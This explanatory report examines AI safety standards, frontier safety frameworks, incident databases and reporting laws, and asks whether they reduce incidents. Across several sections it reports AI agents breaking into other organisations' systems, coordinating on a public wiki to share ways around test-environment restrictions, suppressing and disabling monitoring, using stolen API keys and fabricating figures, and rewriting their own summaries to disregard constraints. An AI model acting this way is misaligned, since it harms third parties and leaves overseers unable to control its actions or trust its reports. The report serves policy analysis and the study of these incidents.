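# AI safety standards bodies and shared frameworks, and whether they reduce incidents

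## Standards bodies, shared frameworks and what would count as evidence

AI safety standards are common rules, definitions and tests that companies follow when they build and release artificial intelligence systems, with the aim of preventing accidents and misuse. Some come from organisations that have written industrial standards for decades, others from government institutes or the AI companies themselves. Chemical makers, nuclear operators, airlines and hospitals have comparable programmes, and researchers have compared safety records with and without some of them. Such comparisons have barely begun for AI. Companies have adopted many common practices since 2023, but it is still unclear whether any of them has made incidents rarer.

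In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little human supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was running them in a security test. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their models entered real computer systems without permission, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI and these three companies all had a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities in a developer's most advanced models to required safeguards. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had listed twelve such frameworks, including these four, and called their effectiveness uncertain.

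In October about 400 scientists argued that voluntary commitments are not enough and asked for an international body to set containment standards (Report.az, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). They may well be right, but the breaches alone do not show that the frameworks failed. The frameworks might have prevented other incidents that nobody will ever count. The companies might not have followed them, or the frameworks might not have covered the route by which the agents got out. All four companies had a framework, so there is no similar developer without one to compare them with.

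### Who writes the standards

A standards body is an organisation that writes common rules, tests or definitions for many companies, with or without power to enforce them. The best-known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which have a joint committee on AI where national delegations have equal votes. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are developing the standards that will supply the technical detail for the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. Standards are mostly voluntary but can become binding when a law refers to them. The process is also slow. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), the ISO/IEC committee responds to proposals from its members instead of setting its own agenda, and standards are typically revised every five years.

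Governments have their own institutes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models. Industry bodies include the Frontier Model Forum, which several leading developers founded. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning another (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). There are also test consortia such as MLCommons, an association of companies and researchers that publishes common benchmarks.

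*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* distinguishes standards for terminology, management processes, measurement, product testing and the interfaces between systems. By 2024 most of the effort had gone into terminology, though it had recently begun to shift towards management processes. A shared vocabulary can help people count incidents more accurately without preventing any, and a management standard prevents incidents only if it changes what engineers do. "Shared framework" is a broader term than "standard" and covers any set of practices, terms or tests that several developers follow, whoever wrote it.

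### Incidents, near misses and exposure

An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm or unauthorised access to someone else's systems. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm. Two events in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) count here as near misses. In July, an Anthropic model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website with a false tip about an unsolved homicide; the site marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. In May and June, AI agents made crude attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada, apparently without success. Other definitions would classify these events differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that some official definitions include harm that almost happened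 and others leave it out.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure against misuse or unwanted behaviour, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a rule that two people must approve a release.

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, and dividing incidents by exposure gives a rate. The right unit depends on the harm. It might be conversations for harmful advice, and hours of agent activity with access to tools for break-ins by agents. Safety testing also counts as exposure. Several of the 2026 break-ins happened during security evaluations, so a standard that requires more testing could produce more break-ins unless the test environments, which should keep a model isolated during training or evaluation, also improve.

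### From adoption to fewer incidents

If a standard reduces incidents, it does so through a chain of events, and a different kind of evidence is needed at each link.

| Level | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | A company signed up | Signatures, published policies |
| Implementation | It did what it promised | Audits, internal records |
| Safeguard performance | Protection became stronger | Attack tests, containment tests |
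| Incidents | Harm fell | Incident rates, set against a comparison group |

Adoption is easy to document because companies announce it, but implementation is harder to see. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments, and they note that there are no standardised external audits of the frontier frameworks. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. For now, these promises about implementation are evidence only of adoption.

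A company can also keep every promise without becoming better protected, if it promised only to run a test or write a report. Showing stronger protection requires measurements, such as those for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. Bengio and colleagues reproduce developers' own figures for models released between May 2024 and August 2025, in which the rate of successful attacks within ten attempts fell but remained fairly high. This is evidence that safeguards improved, but it does not link the improvement to any standard. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently then, which makes test scores weaker evidence of how models behave in use.

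Even when the measurements are sound, better scores may not reduce incidents, because incidents can arise in ways that nobody measured. Tom's Guide reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their break-ins to misconfigured test environments with a live internet connection. A better filter for questions about weapons would not have prevented those. More generally, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared company frameworks with ISO's risk standards and found that the frameworks often leave implicit how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm, and without that translation nobody can say how many incidents a better score should prevent.

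Evidence about whether companies carried out a standard matters even to readers who care only about incidents. If incidents fall after companies adopt a standard, but hardly any of them carried it out, the standard is unlikely to be the cause. The cases that follow differ mainly in how far their evidence extends along the chain from adoption to implementation to incidents.

### Other reasons for a rise or fall

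Suppose that incidents do change after a standard comes in. At least five other things could explain it.

Companies that adopt a standard may already have differed from those that don't, a selection effect that can bias comparisons in either direction. If careful companies sign first, the standard will look effective even if it isn't. If companies sign after a bad year, they will look worse than everyone else, and their return to an ordinary year will then look like an effect of the standard.

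Changes in the models also affect incident counts. A more capable agent may escape a test environment that contained its predecessors, so incidents can rise even as safeguards improve. Anthropic said that its newer models are less prone to the destructive behaviour that one of its models showed in a UK government test, and such a change could lower the count without any contribution from standards bodies.

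Wider use of AI tends to raise incident counts. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford AI Index totals of 149 incidents in 2023 and 362 in 2025, but these are raw counts, not adjusted for use. Limiting use can also lower counts without making each use safer. For example, when OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September over safety concerns, it removed the opportunity for incidents among people who would have used the model.

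Detection is probably the largest difficulty with the 2026 figures. OpenAI said on 25 September that it had notified dozens of outside organisations that its models might have affected, and later raised the number to more than 100 as it learned more about past events. OpenAI and Anthropic were by then investigating tens of thousands of possible incidents, according to an Axios report relayed in Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Reporting is also slow. The false police tip of 18 July became public on 9 October, and the research lab Transluce reported the Canadian attempts to the government only at the end of September, about four months after the earlier attempt. Automated monitoring misses many incidents even in ordinary operations. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Public databases capture even fewer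 incidents, and *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) describes its sample as publicly visible failures, not a census of harm.

Finally, laws and other commitments are being introduced at the same time as voluntary standards. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, were both too recent in February 2026 for Bengio and colleagues to judge their effect. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes plans Australia announced in November for compulsory incident notification and independent evaluation, enforced by a regulator. A developer that adopts a voluntary standard during these months is also preparing for new law, so a drop in its incidents could come from either.

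### Three worked examples

The numbers in these examples are invented.

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much systems are used and what share of incidents developers detect, as well as on how safe the systems are. Suppose developers record 20 incidents in one year and 40 in the next, while use of their systems rises fourfold. If the first year's use is one unit, the rate has halved from 20 incidents per unit to 10, although the count has doubled. If developers detected half of all incidents in the first year and four-fifths in the second, the true counts were 40 and 50, and the true rate fell by about 69%, from 40 to 12.5. If detection instead worsened from four-fifths to two-fifths, the true counts were 25 and 100, and the true rate stayed at 25.

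Incidents can decrease by chance even if a standard does nothing. For example, there might be 10 incidents in the year before a standard takes effect and 5 in the year after, with equal exposure. If the standard had no effect, each of the 15 incidents was as likely to occur in one year as in the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Of the 32,768 possible sequences of 15 tosses, 4,944, or about 15%, would put five or fewer incidents in the second year. This is the one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable if the standard had no effect. So the halving could easily be luck. Many researchers want a p-value below 5%, which would require a fall from 10 incidents to 3 or fewer. A fall from 100 to 50 would be far more convincing, since chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable less than once in ten thousand tries. These calculations assume that incidents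 happen independently. One badly configured test environment can cause several break-ins at once, and clusters like that make chance swings larger.

There may be no catastrophes on record, but a short clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. If six developers operate for three years without a catastrophe, the record covers 18 developer-years. If each developer has a yearly risk *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁸. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 15%, which can be taken as the highest risk still reasonably consistent with the record. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials, which gives 3/18, or one in six. (It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.) At a yearly risk of one in six, the six developers would average one catastrophe a year between them, and three years without one would not rule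 that out. The same record is also compatible with a risk near zero. Lowering the limit to one in a hundred would take 300 clean developer-years, or 50 years for six developers, and the risk would have to stay constant while the models change.

### Studies that could answer the question

One useful study design relies on staggered adoption, where companies take up a practice at different times. A researcher measures the change in incident rates at early adopters and subtracts the change over the same months at companies that have not yet adopted the practice. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influences all the companies equally, such as a general advance in capabilities. The method assumes that incident rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the practice. The White House accord sets the same deadlines for all its signatories, which may be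 good policy but leaves no late adopters among them to compare against.

Where some companies never adopt a framework, a researcher can match each adopter with a non-adopter of similar size, model capability and type of use. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration of November 2026, while Google and Meta did not. But Google and Meta have signed the White House accord, so they are not a comparison group free of safety commitments. Good matches will also be scarce because there are so few frontier developers.

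Randomised rollout avoids much of this difficulty because it can compare units smaller than a company. A developer that runs thousands of test environments could randomly choose which ones receive a new network restriction first, then compare attempted escapes in the two groups before extending the restriction to all. Both groups would contain the same models under the same law, and the developer could monitor them identically. The result would apply only to that practice at that company, and it would be unreliable if agents in one group could communicate with agents in the other. Still, it would probably be stronger evidence about a single safeguard than any comparison of whole companies.

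All of these designs depend on audits of what companies actually did. If incidents stay level after companies adopt a practice, the practice may be useless or nobody may have carried it out, and only an audit can show which. Auditors also have to be careful when a company publishes nothing about a safeguard, because the company may or may not have it. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* therefore distinguishes between documented compliance, absence of evidence and legally established violations.

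The remaining obstacle is the small number of events. Near misses could help because they should be much more common than serious harm, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for recording them. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents, citing aviation's practice of studying near misses (The Straits Times, *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*). Shared categories would help researchers pool cases from several companies. Researchers would also need to know how hard each company had looked for near misses, because the count rises when staff get better at reporting them.

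## Shared definitions and incident reporting

Most published figures on AI incidents come from two collections, and both depend on the press. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, maintains the AI Incident Database, a public archive that Booth (2026), writing in TIME, describes as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors turn the submissions into entries. The other collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor's software searches the world's news every day and writes the entries, so nobody has to submit anything.

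### The two public counts

Each entry in the AI Incident Database covers one event, even if many articles describe it. The entry has a number, a date, a short description, the names of the alleged developer and victims, and links to the articles. When a new case has the same causes, harms and AI system as an old one, the editors can file it as a "variant" of the old entry instead of giving it its own number. The number of entries can therefore stay flat while the same failure keeps happening, so it is a poor measure of whether reporting prevents repeats.

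Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the database had 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Voice&Data (2026) reported 346 for 2025, from another analysis of the same database. Both 2025 totals may have been right when they were counted, since the editors keep adding older events. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the totals for past years change for this reason.

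The recent additions show how much the database's contents depend on what its editors happen to be researching. Between May and July 2026 they added 148 entries. Of the first 122, only about a third describe incidents dated within those months, and one incident is from January 2020. At least a dozen of the 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton (2026), the database's editor, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and then worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

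If a safety framework halved the number of break-ins by AI agents, the database's total would barely change. Atherton put only 11 of the 148 entries under AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, compared with 27 under scams and impersonation and 25 under political influence.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is far larger, with about 17,629 incidents and hazards listed in mid-September 2026. Help Net Security gives a monthly count of 435 at the start of the year and a recent average above 300. Even 300 a month would make 3,600 a year, about ten times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. Part of the gap comes from entries that report statements about AI. Those from a few days in September include a television interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could take over the internet, and a UN official's call for regulation. The proposal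 by several AI executives to slow development appears twice. These entries are a useful record of newspaper coverage, but a safety standard could work perfectly without lowering the monitor's count.

The OECD tries to correct for press attention by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI events in the news. According to the monitor's front page, this share has fallen, while the OECD team that built the system reported in a presentation that it was stable. Either result is more reassuring than the raw count. But the volume of AI news doesn't measure exposure to AI, so the share can fall without anyone being safer, for example if newspapers publish twice as many stories about AI companies' share prices. Press attention also moves between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) found that coverage of some of its 14 themes was growing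 relative to the rest while coverage of others declined.

### Definitions and legal duties

The OECD also defines an AI incident by the harm that a system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly causes. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. This is much broader than a near miss, so an executive's warning can count as a hazard. The OECD has further terms for serious incidents and disasters.

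In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework, a list of 29 pieces of information about an incident, its harm and the AI system involved. Governments and companies can use it to report incidents in the same form, but none are required to. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), by the founder of the AI Incident Database, credits the framework with starting work on incident standards at ISO and at ETSI, a European standards organisation. So far the framework is mainly a shared vocabulary, which would make incident counts easier to compare if people used it.

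The law requires companies to report only a small part of what the OECD's definition covers. The two main reporting schemes are the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53.

| Scheme | What the developer reports | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
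| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused. After the first report, a signatory must update the EU's AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadline for the first report runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring can go months without having to report an incident.

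SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and incident reports under the law go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. It also has a category for models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reports that OpenAI did not have to report the July break-in at Hugging Face under this law.

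Neither scheme requires the developer to tell the public, but SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary of the reports every year from January 2027. Because the reporting thresholds are so high, the summary for 2026 could be almost empty, even though break-ins by AI agents became front-page news that year. An empty summary would not show that the law had prevented incidents. McGregor wrote in June that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute mandatory reports at scale did not yet exist. A bill then before the US Congress, H.R. 9333, would define the main incident terms and open a path to federal reporting.

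### The German wiki

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to Fortune (2026), the agents used it for roughly two months. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported roughly 17,000 posts. The agents exchanged answers to their tasks and ways around the restrictions of their test environment. When a moderator deleted pages, the agents reportedly created backups.

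A group of researchers, including the head of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents, and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not told the public about the episode. It disputed that the activity was hacking and told Reuters that it had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

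The AI Incident Database covers this case in a single entry, *Incident 1668*, dated 24 May 2026, with three reports attached, while the OECD's monitor has at least three entries. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) places the start in May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024. Software wrote both summaries, and both dates are wrong. A chart of incidents by year based on these summaries would show rogue agents active long before these agents existed. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), merges the case with the attack on Hugging Face.

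The legal schemes probably would not have recorded it. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so most of SB 53 does not apply. Evading test restrictions might fall under the law's deception category, but the state would have to show that it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, which is hard to argue from posts on a wiki. Under the EU code, the strongest case for a report is the five-day category for cybersecurity breaches, but even that is doubtful because the site let anyone edit and OpenAI denies that this was hacking. The code also covers serious harm to property, but the few hours the wiki's operator spent cleaning up would hardly qualify.

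The event was still an incident in the sense used here because it mildly harmed someone else's site. It was also useful evidence about safety, since agents that share methods for escaping a test environment may do something worse with them later. Rules based only on damage will miss events like this one.

Reuters reported that the agents had used at least 10 other sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described a group of volunteers who had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Much of this was unconfirmed, and nobody had linked most of the new sites to a particular company. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him.

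These discoveries would make September look like a bad month in any count based on press reports, although the posts on DseWiki had begun in May. The total also depends on whether the AI Incident Database's editors count each site as a separate incident. The database has a separate entry for OpenAI-linked agents that reportedly repurposed a link shortener at Vanderbilt University in June. Treating every other site the same way could add ten or more incidents from one group of agents, while treating the sites as variants of the wiki case would add none.

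### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI promised a disclosure framework after the wiki case and published it on 16 September as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the company said the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for disclosing such behaviour. It hoped its own would be a first step and planned to develop more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators. It was also working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

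Any OpenAI employee can flag a case of unexpected model behaviour, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to make it public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publication. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which the company may have to notify outsiders, have no fixed timetable.

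These tracks sort cases by how much investigation they need, not by severity, and the serious ones will often need the most. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track. So the public could learn within six business days that a model hid a small mistake, while there is no deadline for reporting a break-in at another company. Giving investigators time with a complicated case is reasonable, but the EU code does this by asking for a short first report quickly and the full analysis later. It sets the shortest deadline for the disruption of critical infrastructure.

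OpenAI published six reports along with the framework, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes them. In one, an unreleased model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its work, so as to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. In another, a model looking for a company's earnings figures searched for exposed API keys (credentials for other people's software services) and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.

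The reports class both incidents and warning signs as misalignment. Using someone else's credentials is an incident because it is unauthorised access, while rewriting an internal summary is a warning sign that harmed nobody outside the company. One report can also cover 27 events. OpenAI cautions that the reports describe individual cases and don't show how often misalignment occurs. Researchers therefore can't add them to the database totals or calculate a rate from them.

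Even so, the framework improves on OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI says its disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited until it could collect several cases in one report. It published six reports on the first day, which is some evidence that it has implemented the framework as well as adopted it. To know whether OpenAI keeps to the framework, someone outside the company would need to see which cases employees flagged and which of those it decided not to publish.

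### California's figure of 80

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for allegedly creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about the safety of its testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents on more than 80 occasions in testing.

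The figure of 80 is the state's account of what OpenAI reported about itself, not a count of confirmed attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. The wording also varies between documents. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, while a document from his office cited in Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* refers to at least 80 cyber incidents. Loss of control is a broader category than cyber incidents. It includes, for example, an agent that uploads its work to a public file-sharing site against instructions but doesn't attack anyone. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the attorney general's complaint that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about these events, so outsiders can't sort them by type.

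According to NPR, the state said that the number was higher than OpenAI had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found. The earlier public figures are hard to compare with it because they count different things. In September, OpenAI had acknowledged the Hugging Face breach and the wiki case and then published its six reports, while researchers had found at least 11 websites that the agents had used. OpenAI later sent more than 100 notices, but that figure is a count of organisations, and one loss of control can affect many organisations, or several can affect the same one. The complaint probably reveals events that the public did not know about, but outsiders cannot say how many.

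Neither the state nor OpenAI appears to have given the number of test runs that produced the 80 losses of control. Eighty in a thousand runs would be alarming in a different way from 80 in ten million. The count may also be too low, because developers can't count losses of control that they don't detect. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that the complaint refers to an October report in which OpenAI said that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

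OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem since July, citing its technical report, an independent report, stronger safeguards and the new disclosure framework. He has a point, since other labs have also acknowledged break-ins, and a company that investigates itself thoroughly will report more incidents than one that doesn't. The figure of 80 therefore can't show that OpenAI is less safe than its competitors. But if the state is right that OpenAI had publicly disclosed fewer than 80 cases, that weakens the case for relying on voluntary disclosure.

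### Does reporting prevent repeats?

The argument for incident reporting is that companies can avoid mistakes they know others have made. McGregor started the AI Incident Database because he thought developers lacked a shared record of failures and so were repeating each other's errors. He credits aviation's safety largely to the systematic study of past accidents. Governments also collect reports of failures in other sectors. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, gathers reports of harm from medicines.

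Singapore's proposed pilot is based on the same idea. On 28 October, Prime Minister Wong suggested that a few willing countries first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. According to The Straits Times, he pointed out that safety information about frontier models currently comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also run into serious failures and near misses. Existing rules may not require anyone to report these. A pilot that collected them would have a source of information that doesn't depend on developers being candid or journalists being interested.

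The events of 2026 offer a little support. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic, Meta and Google said that their models had also broken into other organisations. The timing suggests that one disclosure may have led other companies to check their own records, which is how a reporting system should work. But the incidents they reported were old. Only a later fall in new incidents, relative to the amount of testing, would show that the checking had prevented any.

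The main objection to incident reporting is that a report changes nothing by itself. Someone has to notice the event, report it, find the cause and fix it, and other companies with the same weakness have to fix theirs too. If any of these steps fails, more reporting will add paperwork without preventing incidents.

OpenAI's own cases suggest that this is a real problem. In October 2025, according to The Indian Express, a model in a test could not find a source for its answer, so it uploaded a file to a public hosting service and cited that. In April 2026, agents instructed to use only local files shared them through the public internet. The wiki incident followed in May. The episodes differ, but in each one models put material on outside websites because it helped with the task. OpenAI may not have discovered the early ones until much later, in which case a duty to report could not have helped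 without better monitoring. If it did know, knowledge inside the company was not enough to stop the behaviour. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape before the Hugging Face attack, which leaves both possibilities open.

Outside reporting might still have made a difference, since a regulator or another lab might have taken an early warning more seriously than OpenAI did. This is speculation, and it assumes the recipient would have had the staff and authority to act. Fortune reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the wiki case proved the need for mandatory requirements. The case does show that OpenAI's voluntary disclosure was inadequate, but a mandatory scheme with SB 53's thresholds would probably have missed it too.

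Companies also have a strong reason not to record harm in detail. McGregor observes that a plaintiff's lawyer would want to find exactly that kind of internal record. California's lawsuit may reinforce that worry, since its best-known number comes from what OpenAI told the state. Other companies could conclude that they should count less carefully. McGregor favours an approach he attributes to aviation, in which people report failures because they expect the system to prevent a recurrence rather than punish them. That approach is attractive for near misses but harder to defend when a company has broken into someone else's computers and the victim wants compensation. He recommends that governments begin with security incidents, where reporting is already well established and the politics are easier.

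If countries go ahead with Singapore's pilot, they could design it to compare how often failures recur after a fix with how often they recur without one, a comparison that the present databases don't allow. For every report, they would need to record the cause, what the developer changed and when, and whether the same failure appeared again at the same developer or at another company. They would also need to know how much testing or use took place in the meantime.

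## Frontier safety frameworks

In a frontier safety framework, a developer lists the model abilities that could lead to a disaster, sets a level for each, and commits to specific safeguards if a model reaches that level. The developer makes these commitments before it knows how capable its next model will be, so outsiders can later compare them with what it did. Outsiders can learn much less about whether the frameworks reduce harm, since the frameworks mostly concern catastrophes that are too rare to count.

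### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. OpenAI first chooses which capabilities to track. Each capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that older tools could not cause, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The 2025 version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

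A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework sets two for each capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

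OpenAI tests its models against these thresholds during development and before release. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, the company has treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

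Before releasing a model that reaches High capability, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

Under these frameworks, an ability that nobody listed triggers no safeguards, and a weak test can miss an ability that the model has. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, also argued that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, because an instruction to halt development is fairly definite, but OpenAI does decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough.

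### From company policies to law

The first shared promises came in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies signed later. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities but set no thresholds.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed policies with thresholds in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September, and OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its framework in December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and reduce those risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

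Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, a year and a half after the Seoul promise, only 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, although publication is the easiest part of the promise to verify. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

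Lawmakers then built on the companies' policies. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's SB 53 legally requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. But developers still choose their own thresholds, which may give them a reason to promise less.

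OpenAI now has two frameworks as a result. OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet the Californian and European rules, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework sets its threshold for severe harm at about the level of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, far below thousands of deaths. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not track as separate categories, though OpenAI calls most of its levels for these risks exploratory.

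### Common elements and different thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 published frameworks. METR invented this kind of framework, so it is not a neutral observer, but it supports its comparison with quotations that readers can check. All 12 frameworks include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updates. Eleven include measures against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

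Only seven policies, fewer than for any other element, commit the developer to testing in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. Without that commitment, a company can run every test it promised and still underestimate what the model can do.

The policies also vary in the risks they cover. Eleven of the 12 address biological or chemical weapons, but only six address AI that automates AI research. Cohere's covers malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination rather than the catastrophic risks that most of the others address. If researchers simply compared companies with and without a framework, they would be treating very different documents as the same safety measure.

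Companies also define the same danger differently. The table shows the thresholds that METR quotes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic's thresholds come from version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

| Developer | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them |
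| Anthropic | CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme |
| OpenAI | High | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats |
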